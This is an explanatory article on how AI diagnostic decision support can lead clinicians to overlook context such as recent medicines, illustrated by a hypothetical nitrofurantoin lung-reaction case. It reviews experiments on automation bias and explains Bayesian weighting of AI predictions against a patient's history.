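# Symptoms and medicines overlooked when AI suggests a diagnosis

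## What gets overlooked when an algorithm suggests a diagnosis

Diagnostic decision support is software that suggests, ranks or scores possible diagnoses for a clinician, who makes the decision. Some programs read X-rays, some monitor hospital records for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and some answer typed questions about a patient. Each program uses only some of the information about a patient. Contextual information is anything else the clinician knows or could learn, such as when the symptoms began and which medicines the patient started recently. A clinician who focuses mainly on the software's suggestion can overlook this information and miss the correct diagnosis.

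This case is hypothetical. A 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever, a dry cough and breathlessness. Eight days earlier she started nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for urinary infections. Image software marks a probable lung opacity, an area that looks whiter than healthy lung, on her chest X-ray. The doctors look at the marked area, agree that something is there, diagnose pneumonia and treat it. Nobody connects the date she started nitrofurantoin with the date she fell ill.

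The patient is invented, but nitrofurantoin can cause this lung reaction, and day eight is a typical time for it to appear. The US product label, published by the FDA, says acute lung reactions usually occur within the first week of treatment. *Nitrofurantoin-Induced Pulmonary Toxicity* (Batzlaff and Koroscil, 2020) cites a small case series with an average onset of 8.7 days. Pneumotox, a database of drug-induced lung disease, gives a range of a few days to one or two weeks, and a 2025 review by Kaye, Shah and colleagues, also titled *Nitrofurantoin-Induced Pulmonary Toxicity*, gives a range of hours to weeks. Day eight is one day later than the label's usual period but consistent with the other three sources.

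Her symptoms also fit a reaction to nitrofurantoin. In *Nitrofurantoin*, the UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2023), lists fever, chills, cough, chest pain and breathlessness, together with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or cells) or fluid around the lung on the X-ray. Pneumonia can cause all of these, and it is much more likely before anyone asks about medicines, since Kaye and colleagues put acute nitrofurantoin reactions at about 1 in 5,000 patients after first exposure. Treating her for pneumonia while the cause is uncertain may therefore be sensible. But the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain her findings, never included a drug reaction, so nobody considered whether to stop the nitrofurantoin. The MHRA advises stopping it immediately if symptoms of lung damage occur, and it issued that reminder after a coroner reported the death of a patient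 who had taken a 10-day course.

By day eight, the woman may have just finished her nitrofurantoin, since UK courses for an infection last three to seven days and the US label specifies seven. A list of her *current* medicines might then omit it. She might also begin to recover just as the pneumonia treatment starts, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis. *Recurrent acute nitrofurantoin-induced pulmonary toxicity* describes a similar case. The patient's doctors saw infiltrates on the X-ray, diagnosed pneumonia and prescribed another antibiotic. She stopped nitrofurantoin at the same time and improved over three days. Ten days later she restarted it and was soon back in the emergency department.

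### How the start date gets lost

Three different failures could produce the constructed case, and they call for different remedies.

Perhaps nobody gathered the information. The clinic that prescribed the nitrofurantoin may keep separate records, and a breathless patient may not think a bladder infection worth mentioning. Batzlaff and Koroscil describe a 70-year-old woman with the slow, chronic form of the reaction, whose use of the drug was also missed at first. She had a CT scan, an examination of her airways and lung biopsies during a hospital admission, but did not mention until a follow-up visit that she had taken nitrofurantoin for about 15 months, which explained her illness.

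A nurse may have asked and typed the answer into a note, but the algorithm never received it. Software that takes only an image returns the same result whether or not the woman takes nitrofurantoin. Other tools have a milder version of this limit. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues, 2020) points out that algorithms need quantifiable inputs and handle ambiguous information badly, so their predictions reach the doctor without the clinical context. The output may not reveal this gap. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an "unsafe failure mode" in which a system returns a low risk of disease although relevant data are missing, and the clinician cannot tell how unreliable the figure is.

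A doctor may also have a drug's start date on record but give it no weight. *Missed identification of lung fibrosis resulting from nitrofurantoin* (Venkatachalam and Tang, 2025) describes a 76-year-old patient who took the drug long-term to prevent urinary infections. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia at the first admission. Four months later the patient returned with similar symptoms and a worse X-ray, and the team continued nitrofurantoin without considering its role. Doctors suspected the drug only at the third visit, and the patient died a few months later. Better data entry would not have helped, because the hospital already had the start date.

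### What the tools read and return

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts decision support tools with older diagnostic instruments. A laboratory analyser supplies a measurement for the clinician to interpret, whereas decision support supplies the interpretation itself, which enters the clinician's thinking directly. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, describes a matching change in the clinician's job, from making the decision to reviewing an AI's output. How much a reviewer can catch depends partly on what went into the tool, which varies a good deal.

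An image classifier analyses the pixels of an image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or a retinal scan. Its developers train it on images that people have already labelled, and it returns a label or a probability, sometimes with a map of the areas that contributed most to the result. In the constructed case, the software correctly found an opacity. But an opacity has many possible causes, and a chest X-ray does not show which medicines the patient took last week.

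A risk alert is designed to detect a condition chosen in advance. Its score is calculated from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, and the system displays either the score or a warning once the score passes a threshold. A sepsis alert might well have fired for this woman, and more blood tests would not necessarily have corrected it. *Nitrofurantoin-associated Acute Pulmonary Toxicity Mimicking Severe Sepsis with Significantly Elevated Procalcitonin* describes a patient who fell ill within two days of using the drug and had a very high level of procalcitonin, a blood marker that generally indicates bacterial sepsis, yet the doctors found no infection. The absence of an alert can also mislead. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating such systems, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as reassurance.

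A differential-diagnosis generator takes the findings a clinician enters, typically age, sex, symptoms and test results, and returns a list of conditions that could explain them, often in order of likelihood. Older versions use rules written by experts, and Challen and colleagues note that such systems have struggled with the breadth and variety of information in ordinary diagnosis. The list depends heavily on what the clinician chooses to enter. If the clinician enters "fever, dry cough, breathlessness, lung opacity", pneumonia will probably be near the top. A drug reaction is much more likely to appear if the clinician also enters the drug, which requires someone to have already thought of it.

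An LLM assistant uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It generates a prose answer from its training text, what the clinician types or pastes in and, in some installations, text from the patient's record. The answer may be a differential diagnosis, an explanation or a follow-up question. Because the assistant accepts ordinary sentences, a clinician can enter "started nitrofurantoin eight days ago" exactly as the nurse wrote it. A mistaken answer can read as fluently as a correct one. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, warns that users easily overlook the models' fabrications because people tend to defer to automated aids.

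### Names for the errors

That deference is automation bias, which means giving a computer's output more weight than it deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the constructed case, the doctors see the marked opacity on the X-ray screen and skip the questions about medicines that they might otherwise have asked. The mark is accurate, but they give it too much weight by treating a finding as a diagnosis.

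Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which incorrect prescribing alerts produced both. One kind is the omission error, in which people miss something because the computer did not point to it. The team makes this error when it does not examine nitrofurantoin because nothing on the screen concerned medicines.

A commission error is acting on wrong computer advice. Strictly speaking, this case doesn't contain one, because the opacity was really there. If the software had instead displayed the word "pneumonia", the doctors would have made a commission error when they prescribed treatment because of it. The woman would have received the same care, but the distinction matters to anyone who evaluates these tools. Testing the image software on this X-ray would give a correct result, and the omission error would not appear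 in its accuracy figures.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one has seen. Suppose the next morning's blood count shows raised eosinophils, white blood cells that often increase in allergic reactions. The MHRA lists this among the usual features of the acute nitrofurantoin reaction, so it ought to prompt doctors to reconsider the diagnosis. Doctors who explain it away because they already have pneumonia in mind are anchoring.

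Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking the plausible alternatives. This happens earlier in the woman's story, when a doctor writes "pneumonia" in the notes and stops taking the history. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with both premature closure and delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. A computer's suggestion could plausibly encourage either anchoring or premature closure. AHRQ warns that clinicians may be less likely to consider uncommon alternatives once an AI model has suggested a plausible diagnosis, even when the patient's condition warrants it.

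### The same errors without AI

In the real nitrofurantoin cases above, doctors missed the drug without any algorithm involved, so far as their accounts show. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, a survey of physicians about their own diagnostic errors, anchoring and premature closure were among the most common biases, and failures in gathering data also contributed substantially. Deference to machines is an old problem too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

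*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that involved no software. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students diagnosed 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for instance, the patient had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' mean accuracy was 0.27 without such a detail, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning.

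Students spent about 11% less time per word on the case when the misleading detail came at the beginning than when it was absent. When the detail came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly. We would expect this pattern if an early answer makes people read the rest less carefully, and an algorithm's suggestion can arrive just as early. The evidence is limited because the participants were students who found the cases hard even without the distraction, and they had been told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct. Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that students may have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea, which would also shorten the reading time.

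They also argue that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to misleading details in the first place. In the constructed case, a doctor who has never learned that nitrofurantoin can injure the lungs may read the start date carefully and still miss its significance. An algorithm could help here by suggesting a cause the doctor had not considered. Designers have had this aim for some time. *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design*, which concerns a decision support system for bedside nurses, proposes countering premature closure by prompting clinicians to check all the possible diagnoses, especially the severe ones.

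Sánchez allows that a system could in principle prevent many missed diagnoses by raising suspicion of a dangerous disease at the right moment. He expects the benefit to be greatest where the software improves access to relevant knowledge without adding to the clinician's mental load, though none of the studies he identified had tested this directly. An LLM assistant might well list a nitrofurantoin reaction if it were given the woman's symptoms, her medicines and their start dates, but it would be much less likely to if it were given only the X-ray report and the word "cough".

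## What experiments show when the suggestion is wrong

A wrong suggestion harms a patient only if the clinician follows it. To find out how often that happens, researchers mostly run vignette studies, in which clinicians diagnose written cases instead of real patients. The researchers know the correct diagnosis for each case, so they can show some participants a wrong suggestion and others a right one, then compare their answers. This method is less suited to studying overlooked medicines, because each case already includes whatever its writer thought relevant. Participants don't have to look for missing information, for example by calling the clinic that prescribed an antibiotic.

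### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether doctors trained to use LLMs would still accept bad advice from one. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran it in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to conventional diagnostic resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

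Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. On the leading diagnosis alone, the two groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

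These figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. The averages appear to cover all six cases, but the flawed group received wrong advice in only three. If sound advice helped both groups equally, the gap in those three cases was about 28 points rather than 14. NEJM Clinician also reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the rest were unlikely to be misled by its errors. Scores varied more in the flawed group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if doctors scored normally on some cases and much worse on others.

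ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. It calls the altered material "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that an LLM produces fluently. It gives no example and does not say whether any of the errors concerned a symptom or a medicine.

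That gap limits what we can learn from the trial about the nitrofurantoin case. If a researcher replaces "pneumonia" with "heart failure" at the top of ChatGPT's list, a doctor who accepts the change makes a commission error, but could have caught it by comparing the answer with the findings in the vignette. If the researcher instead deletes "drug reaction" from the list, the remaining diagnoses are all plausible, and the doctor can catch the error only by thinking of one that isn't there. Both changes would fit the registry's description, but they test different skills, and doctors might well be worse at noticing an omission.

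The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows how much worse doctors did with flawed recommendations than with good ones, but not whether they did worse than they would have alone. Other trials don't settle this, because the benefit of LLM access differs so much between them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes one in which 58 physicians diagnosed six vignettes. Those with an LLM averaged 71.4%, and those with conventional resources averaged 42.6%. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Qazi's participants might have done better with flawed advice than with none if the first result applied to them, but would have done clearly worse if the second did.

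Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It shows only that the course did not fully protect doctors from wrong suggestions, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial conditions may also have been easier than everyday practice. Doctors had twelve minutes a case, which is generous for a busy clinic, and the registry record lists time pressure, long shifts and fatigue among the conditions that could make automation bias worse.

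ChatGPT-4o is no longer a current model, which weakens the result somewhat. But the researchers chose the errors, so the trial measures how doctors respond to a wrong answer, regardless of how often a model gives one. A later trial of on-screen accuracy signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six vignettes in the same way.

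### A biased model beside a full description of the patient

An older and larger study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023), does include a comparison with unaided diagnosis. It surveyed clinicians at hospitals across 13 US states, using vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). A patient could have one of these, several or none.

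This is close to the situation of the 72-year-old woman on nitrofurantoin. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, each description gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A full set had nine patients: two without help, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. In three of the six AI cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. For example, one version overstated the chance of pneumonia in patients over 80, and another that of heart failure in patients with obesity.

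The model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see an explanation as well whenever a score reached 50. It took the form of a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray that had contributed most to the score. Live Science gives these accuracy figures:

| What the clinician saw | Accuracy of the clinicians' diagnoses |
|---|---|
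| No AI | about 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | only slightly above 61.7% |

Without explanations, the standard model added about 3 points and the biased one took away about 11. A tool that performed like the standard model in four cases out of five and like the biased one in the fifth would leave clinicians about as accurate as they were without AI. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the study was not designed to find a break-even point, but it gives buyers some idea of how few bad suggestions can cancel the benefit of the good ones. Clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased model (55.1% of the time) than without AI (70.3%).

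Missing information cannot explain the fall. The clinicians had reached 73% from the same kinds of findings when they worked alone, and the biased model did not remove any of the information they were shown. Similarly, the doctors in the published nitrofurantoin case had the drug's start date on record but gave it no weight.

It is less clear how much of the loss is automation bias. A clinician who has seen a model's predictions for only a handful of patients has little basis for judging how far to trust it. Anyone who gives an adviser's opinion some weight will do worse when the adviser is wrong, even if that trust was reasonable beforehand. Half of the AI predictions in this survey came from a biased model, a much worse record than most clinicians would expect of software their hospital had bought. I think the 11-point loss reflects ordinary trust in a bad tool, with some part of it due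 to excessive trust.

When the model was biased, the heatmaps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to discard the prediction, but few seem to have done so, perhaps because they lacked the skill, since the study included no radiologists. Heatmaps are also poorly suited to revealing these biases. For example, an overlay on the X-ray can't show that a score is high because the patient is 83.

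Specialists who routinely read medical images may not gain much from such overlays either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the researchers added a heatmap-style explanation, and that last increase was not statistically significant. The study reported only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how the neurosurgeons did when the prediction was wrong. Even a faultless heatmap of the woman's chest X-ray would not help her doctors notice an overlooked medicine, because it would only direct them back to the opacity.

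Wrong suggestions can lower radiologists' accuracy by far more than 11 points. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting them. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

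Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the respiratory survey, but the run of ten correct suggestions may partly explain why the losses were so large. That run is also the most realistic feature of the design, because a hospital's software is usually right and its users learn to expect that. Sánchez cautions against applying the percentages to practice, partly because the system was simulated and no algorithm produced the suggestions.

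### Second chances

Clinicians can correct an error made on the first day because they see what happens next. If the woman is still taking nitrofurantoin and is no better after three days of treatment for pneumonia, her doctors should become less confident in the diagnosis. They will do so only if they treat her lack of improvement as evidence against the original suggestion.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied this kind of learning in 223 physicians. The physicians saw outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions but didn't learn from them as they should have. Their judgments concerned treatment, so the result applies to diagnosis only by analogy. The analogy seems fair to me, since "this patient has pneumonia" and "this drug works" are both beliefs that a patient's progress can undermine. If physicians keep believing that a drug works because an algorithm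 proposed it, they may keep believing a diagnosis for the same reason.

Doctors can be slow to learn from outcomes even without an algorithm, as the team in Venkatachalam and Tang's case was. Vinas and colleagues add a reason to doubt that follow-up will reliably catch a tool's mistakes. A hospital that plans to rely on noticing when a patient doesn't get better should have a more definite check, such as a fixed point at which someone reviews the diagnosis and the medicines again.

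Clinicians might also correct themselves if they could sense when an AI was misleading them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students worked through a diagnostic case in a web application. They ranked their differential diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

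Accuracy rose overall, improving for 65 students, worsening for 26 and staying the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but their ratings did not indicate whether it had made them more or less accurate. If these students are representative, noticing the software's influence would not help clinicians guard against its errors.

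The students were beginners, and the researchers planted no errors, so this exercise shows how an ordinary chatbot affected their rankings, not how a known wrong answer would have. No comparison group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, and some students would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, for better or worse. The students who scored worst at first improved the most, but that can happen by chance, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next. Even so, of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 26, more than a quarter, ended up with a worse answer after using the chatbot than they had reached alone.

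### Electrocardiograms in practice

For decades, electrocardiograph machines have printed a suggested interpretation beside the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which the clinician can cross out. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of atrial fibrillation in which clinicians did not correct a quarter of the mistaken readings. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary antiarrhythmics (drugs to control heart rhythm) and unnecessary anticoagulation (treatment that makes the blood less likely to clot).

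The vignettes cannot supply this kind of evidence, since answers in an online survey don't determine whether a patient receives a blood thinner. Encouragingly, clinicians did not accept the machine's mistake in three-quarters of cases. The mammogram readers did much worse when their suggestions were wrong. One possible reason is that clinicians know the printed interpretations are fallible, whereas the radiologists had just watched a new product get ten out of ten.

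I hesitate to expect doctors to catch an overlooked medicine at the same rate. A doctor can check a reading of atrial fibrillation in seconds by looking at the tracing, which is on the same sheet as the machine's interpretation. To check whether nitrofurantoin explains an opacity, the doctor has to leave the X-ray, find out what the patient has been taking and since when, and know that the drug can injure the lungs. That may take a telephone call, and nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to check.

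When a doctor misses an error in a machine reading and prescribes an unnecessary rhythm drug, as in the electrocardiogram study, that drug becomes a possible cause of any later symptoms. If an AI then suggests a diagnosis for those symptoms, whoever reviews it has one more medicine to consider.

### What a wrong answer does not reveal

Automation bias, as Mosier and colleagues defined it, affects how people search for information as well as how they use it. The experiments on diagnosis, however, mostly measure whether the final answer was right.

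Suppose two doctors see "pneumonia" on the screen for the 72-year-old woman and both give that answer. The first never opened the list of medicines. The second read the nitrofurantoin entry, thought of a lung reaction, and decided it was too rare to pursue. Both would be scored the same in a study that counts wrong answers. A prompt to check recent medicines might help the first doctor but not the second, who had already checked and might instead need to hear that the timing made the reaction more likely than usual.

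Jabbour and colleagues' survey could not have distinguished a clinician who suspected a drug reaction from one who had no idea what was wrong. It asked about three diseases, so the first clinician could express the suspicion only by rating all three as unlikely, and the second might have given the same ratings.

Qazi's trial came closer because of how the researchers scored it. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan they registered beforehand, describes the scoring. For each case, the doctors gave their top three diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. They also listed the findings that supported each diagnosis and the findings that opposed it, for up to two points each time. They could earn more points by naming the leading diagnosis and proposing up to three next steps. If the scoring works as described, the supporting and opposing findings account for about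 half of the available points.

Those lists are the closest any of these trials comes to recording what doctors noticed. If a vignette mentioned a new medicine, a doctor who thought it relevant would probably list it as evidence for or against a diagnosis. The trial's abstract, however, reports only the combined score and the score for the leading diagnosis. Overlooking a symptom and ordering the wrong test both lower the combined score, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Researchers could count how often each group's written answers mentioned a particular symptom or drug, which would be far cheaper than running a new trial.

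Such a count might understate how often doctors overlook these details in ordinary work, because the trial's form required them to look for evidence against their own diagnosis. An emergency department's notes don't usually require that. A doctor who has to fill in a box headed "findings against" may go back to the case and notice the medicine.

The choice of cases also limits what experiments can show. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians in Japan read 16 vignettes drawn from real patients, containing only the history and vital signs. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. In eight of the vignettes, the list did not include the correct diagnosis. The design is promising for studying omission errors because the AI made these omissions without researchers planting them. But the confirmed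 diagnoses were conditions such as asthma, pancreatitis, heart failure and pneumonia, and none of the 16 was a drug reaction, so the experiment could not show whether doctors miss medicines as a cause.

In one registered study, drug-related harm is what physicians have to find. FindATrial's *Evaluating a device for detecting drug-induced medical errors using simulated cases* describes a plan to give simulated cases to emergency physicians with at least three years' experience. The investigators intend to record the physicians' responses at two points and the resources they use. Recording the resources could help to distinguish doctors who looked something up and dismissed it from those who never looked.

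More direct measurements are possible. An electronic record can log who opened the medicine list and when, which would show whether clinicians open it less often or later after seeing a suggestion. Eye tracking could show whether a doctor looked at a medicine's start date. Neither method shows how the clinician interpreted the information, so a study would work best if it also collected written reasons, as Qazi and colleagues did. Al Essa and colleagues used a cruder measure, reading time, but their experiment included no software, so it cannot show how an algorithm's suggestion affects a clinician's reading.

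Even a complete record of what doctors read would miss the medicines that nobody wrote down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM support have used static written cases or structured tasks. In its experiment, the AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. A suggestion at that stage can affect which questions doctors ask, including whether they ask about medicines. To measure that effect, researchers would have to instruct the simulated patient to mention a relevant medicine only if asked, then compare how many doctors asked about it with and without seeing the AI's suggestion.

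## Weighing the suggestion against the patient's history

After asking a patient about medicines, a doctor still has to decide how much the answer should change the diagnosis. Probability theory gives a definite rule for this, and researchers can measure how clinicians depart from it.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare two possibilities. If pneumonia is nine times as likely as a drug reaction, the odds are 9:1. When the doctor learns something new, the rule is to multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio:

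P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

A and B are the two diagnoses, and E is the new fact. P means probability and the bar means "given", so P(E | A) is the probability of finding E in a patient who has A. The left side is the odds once the doctor knows E. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours A, one below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

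Suppose the only plausible diagnoses are pneumonia and a drug reaction, with odds of 9:1 in favor of pneumonia, or a 90% probability. The doctor then learns that the patient started a new medicine eight days ago. If this timing is ten times as common among patients with a drug reaction as among patients with pneumonia, the likelihood ratio for pneumonia is 1/10. The odds fall to 0.9:1, and the probability of pneumonia falls to 0.9/1.9, or 47%. These numbers are invented, and real cases may start far from 9:1. If the odds had started at 999:1, the same timing would have left the probability of pneumonia at 99%.

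A doctor may know the start date and still give it too little weight. A doctor who gives it half its proper weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, in effect divides the odds by the square root of 10 (about 3.2) instead of by 10. The odds become about 2.8:1, and the probability of pneumonia falls only to 74%.

Whether the gap between 47% and 74% matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a drug reaction does twice as much harm as stopping the medicine unnecessarily, the doctor should stop it whenever the chance of a reaction is above one in three. The doctor using full weight estimates that chance at 53% and the doctor using half weight estimates it at 26%, so only the first would stop the medicine. If missing the reaction does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 9% and both should stop it.

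### Why an opacity score cannot choose between two causes

Suppose image software gives the same patient a high score for a lung opacity. To use the score in choosing between pneumonia and a drug reaction, the doctor needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such a score occurs with one than with the other. Both conditions produce opacities, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near 9:1. Scoring opacities more accurately would not change this, because the score doesn't measure what caused them. A program trained to recognise the typical pattern of one condition might do somewhat better, if the two tend to look different on an X-ray.

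A high score can still feel like confirmation of pneumonia, because it makes other explanations less likely. Suppose that before the X-ray the patient had a 45% chance of pneumonia, a 5% chance of a drug reaction and a 50% chance of something that rarely causes an opacity, such as bronchitis. Suppose also that opacities appear in 90% of patients with either of the first two conditions and in 10% of the rest. Finding an opacity raises the chance of pneumonia from 45% to 81%, but also the chance of a drug reaction from 5% to 9%. The doctor therefore has more reason to ask about medicines after seeing the opacity, which is the opposite of what happened in the constructed nitrofurantoin case.

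The patient's history can separate causes that look alike in an image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough supports pneumonia, and cancer becomes more likely without one.

### Counting one image twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that an opacity is present, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common when there is a real opacity as when there isn't. The odds become 4:1, or 80%. An AI then reads the same image and also reports an opacity. If that report also has a likelihood ratio of 4 and she multiplies again, she gets 16:1, or 94%.

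But the AI may have based its report on the same shadow. If it used nothing else, she has already counted that evidence, and the right answer is still 80%. Two readings of one image usually overlap only in part, so the right answer will often lie between 80% and 94%. Double counting is much less likely with a medicine's start date, since software that reads only the image has not used the date.

### A formula for the mistakes

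Agarwal and colleagues describe both kinds of mistake with one equation, which they adapt from earlier work by the economist David Grether. For one patient and one possible finding, such as an opacity, it is:

log( pₕ(ω=1 | sᴬ, sᴴ) / pₕ(ω=0 | sᴬ, sᴴ) ) = b × log( πₕ(sᴬ | ω=1, s̃) / πₕ(sᴬ | ω=0, s̃) ) + d × log( πₕ(ω=1 | sᴴ) / πₕ(ω=0 | sᴴ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | the person making the judgment |
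| ω | the truth: 1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent |
| sᴬ | the AI's prediction |
| sᴴ | everything else the person uses, including their own reading of the image and any history |
| pₕ | the probability the person actually believes |
| πₕ | the correct probability, given the same information |
| s̃ | the part of sᴴ that the person allows for when judging how much the AI's prediction adds |
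| b | the weight the person gives the AI's prediction |
| d | the weight the person gives their own information |

The left side is the logarithm of the person's final odds. For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1 and s̃ equals all of sᴴ, so the equation becomes Bayes' rule written with logarithms.

Automation neglect means giving a computer's output less weight than it deserves. Agarwal and colleagues define it slightly differently, as giving the AI less weight (b) than one's own information (d). The two definitions agree in practice as long as d is no more than 1. Agarwal and colleagues call the reverse, where b is larger than d, automation bias.

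Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's prediction and one's own information as separate evidence when they overlap. This corresponds to an empty s̃ in the equation. The radiologist who went from 80% to 94% made this mistake, even though she weighted each reading correctly on its own.

The equation doesn't separate the radiologist's reading of the image from the patient's history, a limit that matters for overlooked medicines. Both are part of sᴴ and share the weight d, so a radiologist who trusts her own eyes and ignores the history could have much the same d as one who does the opposite. For the same reason, the equation has no separate symbol for the half weight on the start date in the first example.

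### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues used this framework in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions based only on the image. The radiologists knew this, and they saw 50 example cases with its predictions before they began.

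Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without AI, which they needed to estimate b and d.

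Many of these findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the standard. They read every case with its history, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the average of the radiologists' five probabilities was above 50%. The researchers then measured how far each participant's probability was from that verdict. If the panel's verdict was "present" and a participant said 70%, the deviation was 0.30. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

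With the X-ray alone, the average deviation was 0.226. The ranges below are approximate and follow from the published standard errors:

| What was added | Change in deviation (lower is better) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | −0.009 | −0.017 to −0.001 |
| AI predictions | +0.003 | −0.005 to +0.011 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.001 | −0.009 to +0.011 |

History cut the deviation by 4.0%, and the AI produced no average gain. The last row is the interaction, which shows whether history helped more or less when the AI was also on the screen. It was close to zero, so the AI did not measurably reduce the value of history. However, the range is wide compared with the benefit of history. The data are compatible with an interaction of +0.009, which would cancel that benefit, and also with history being twice as useful with the AI.

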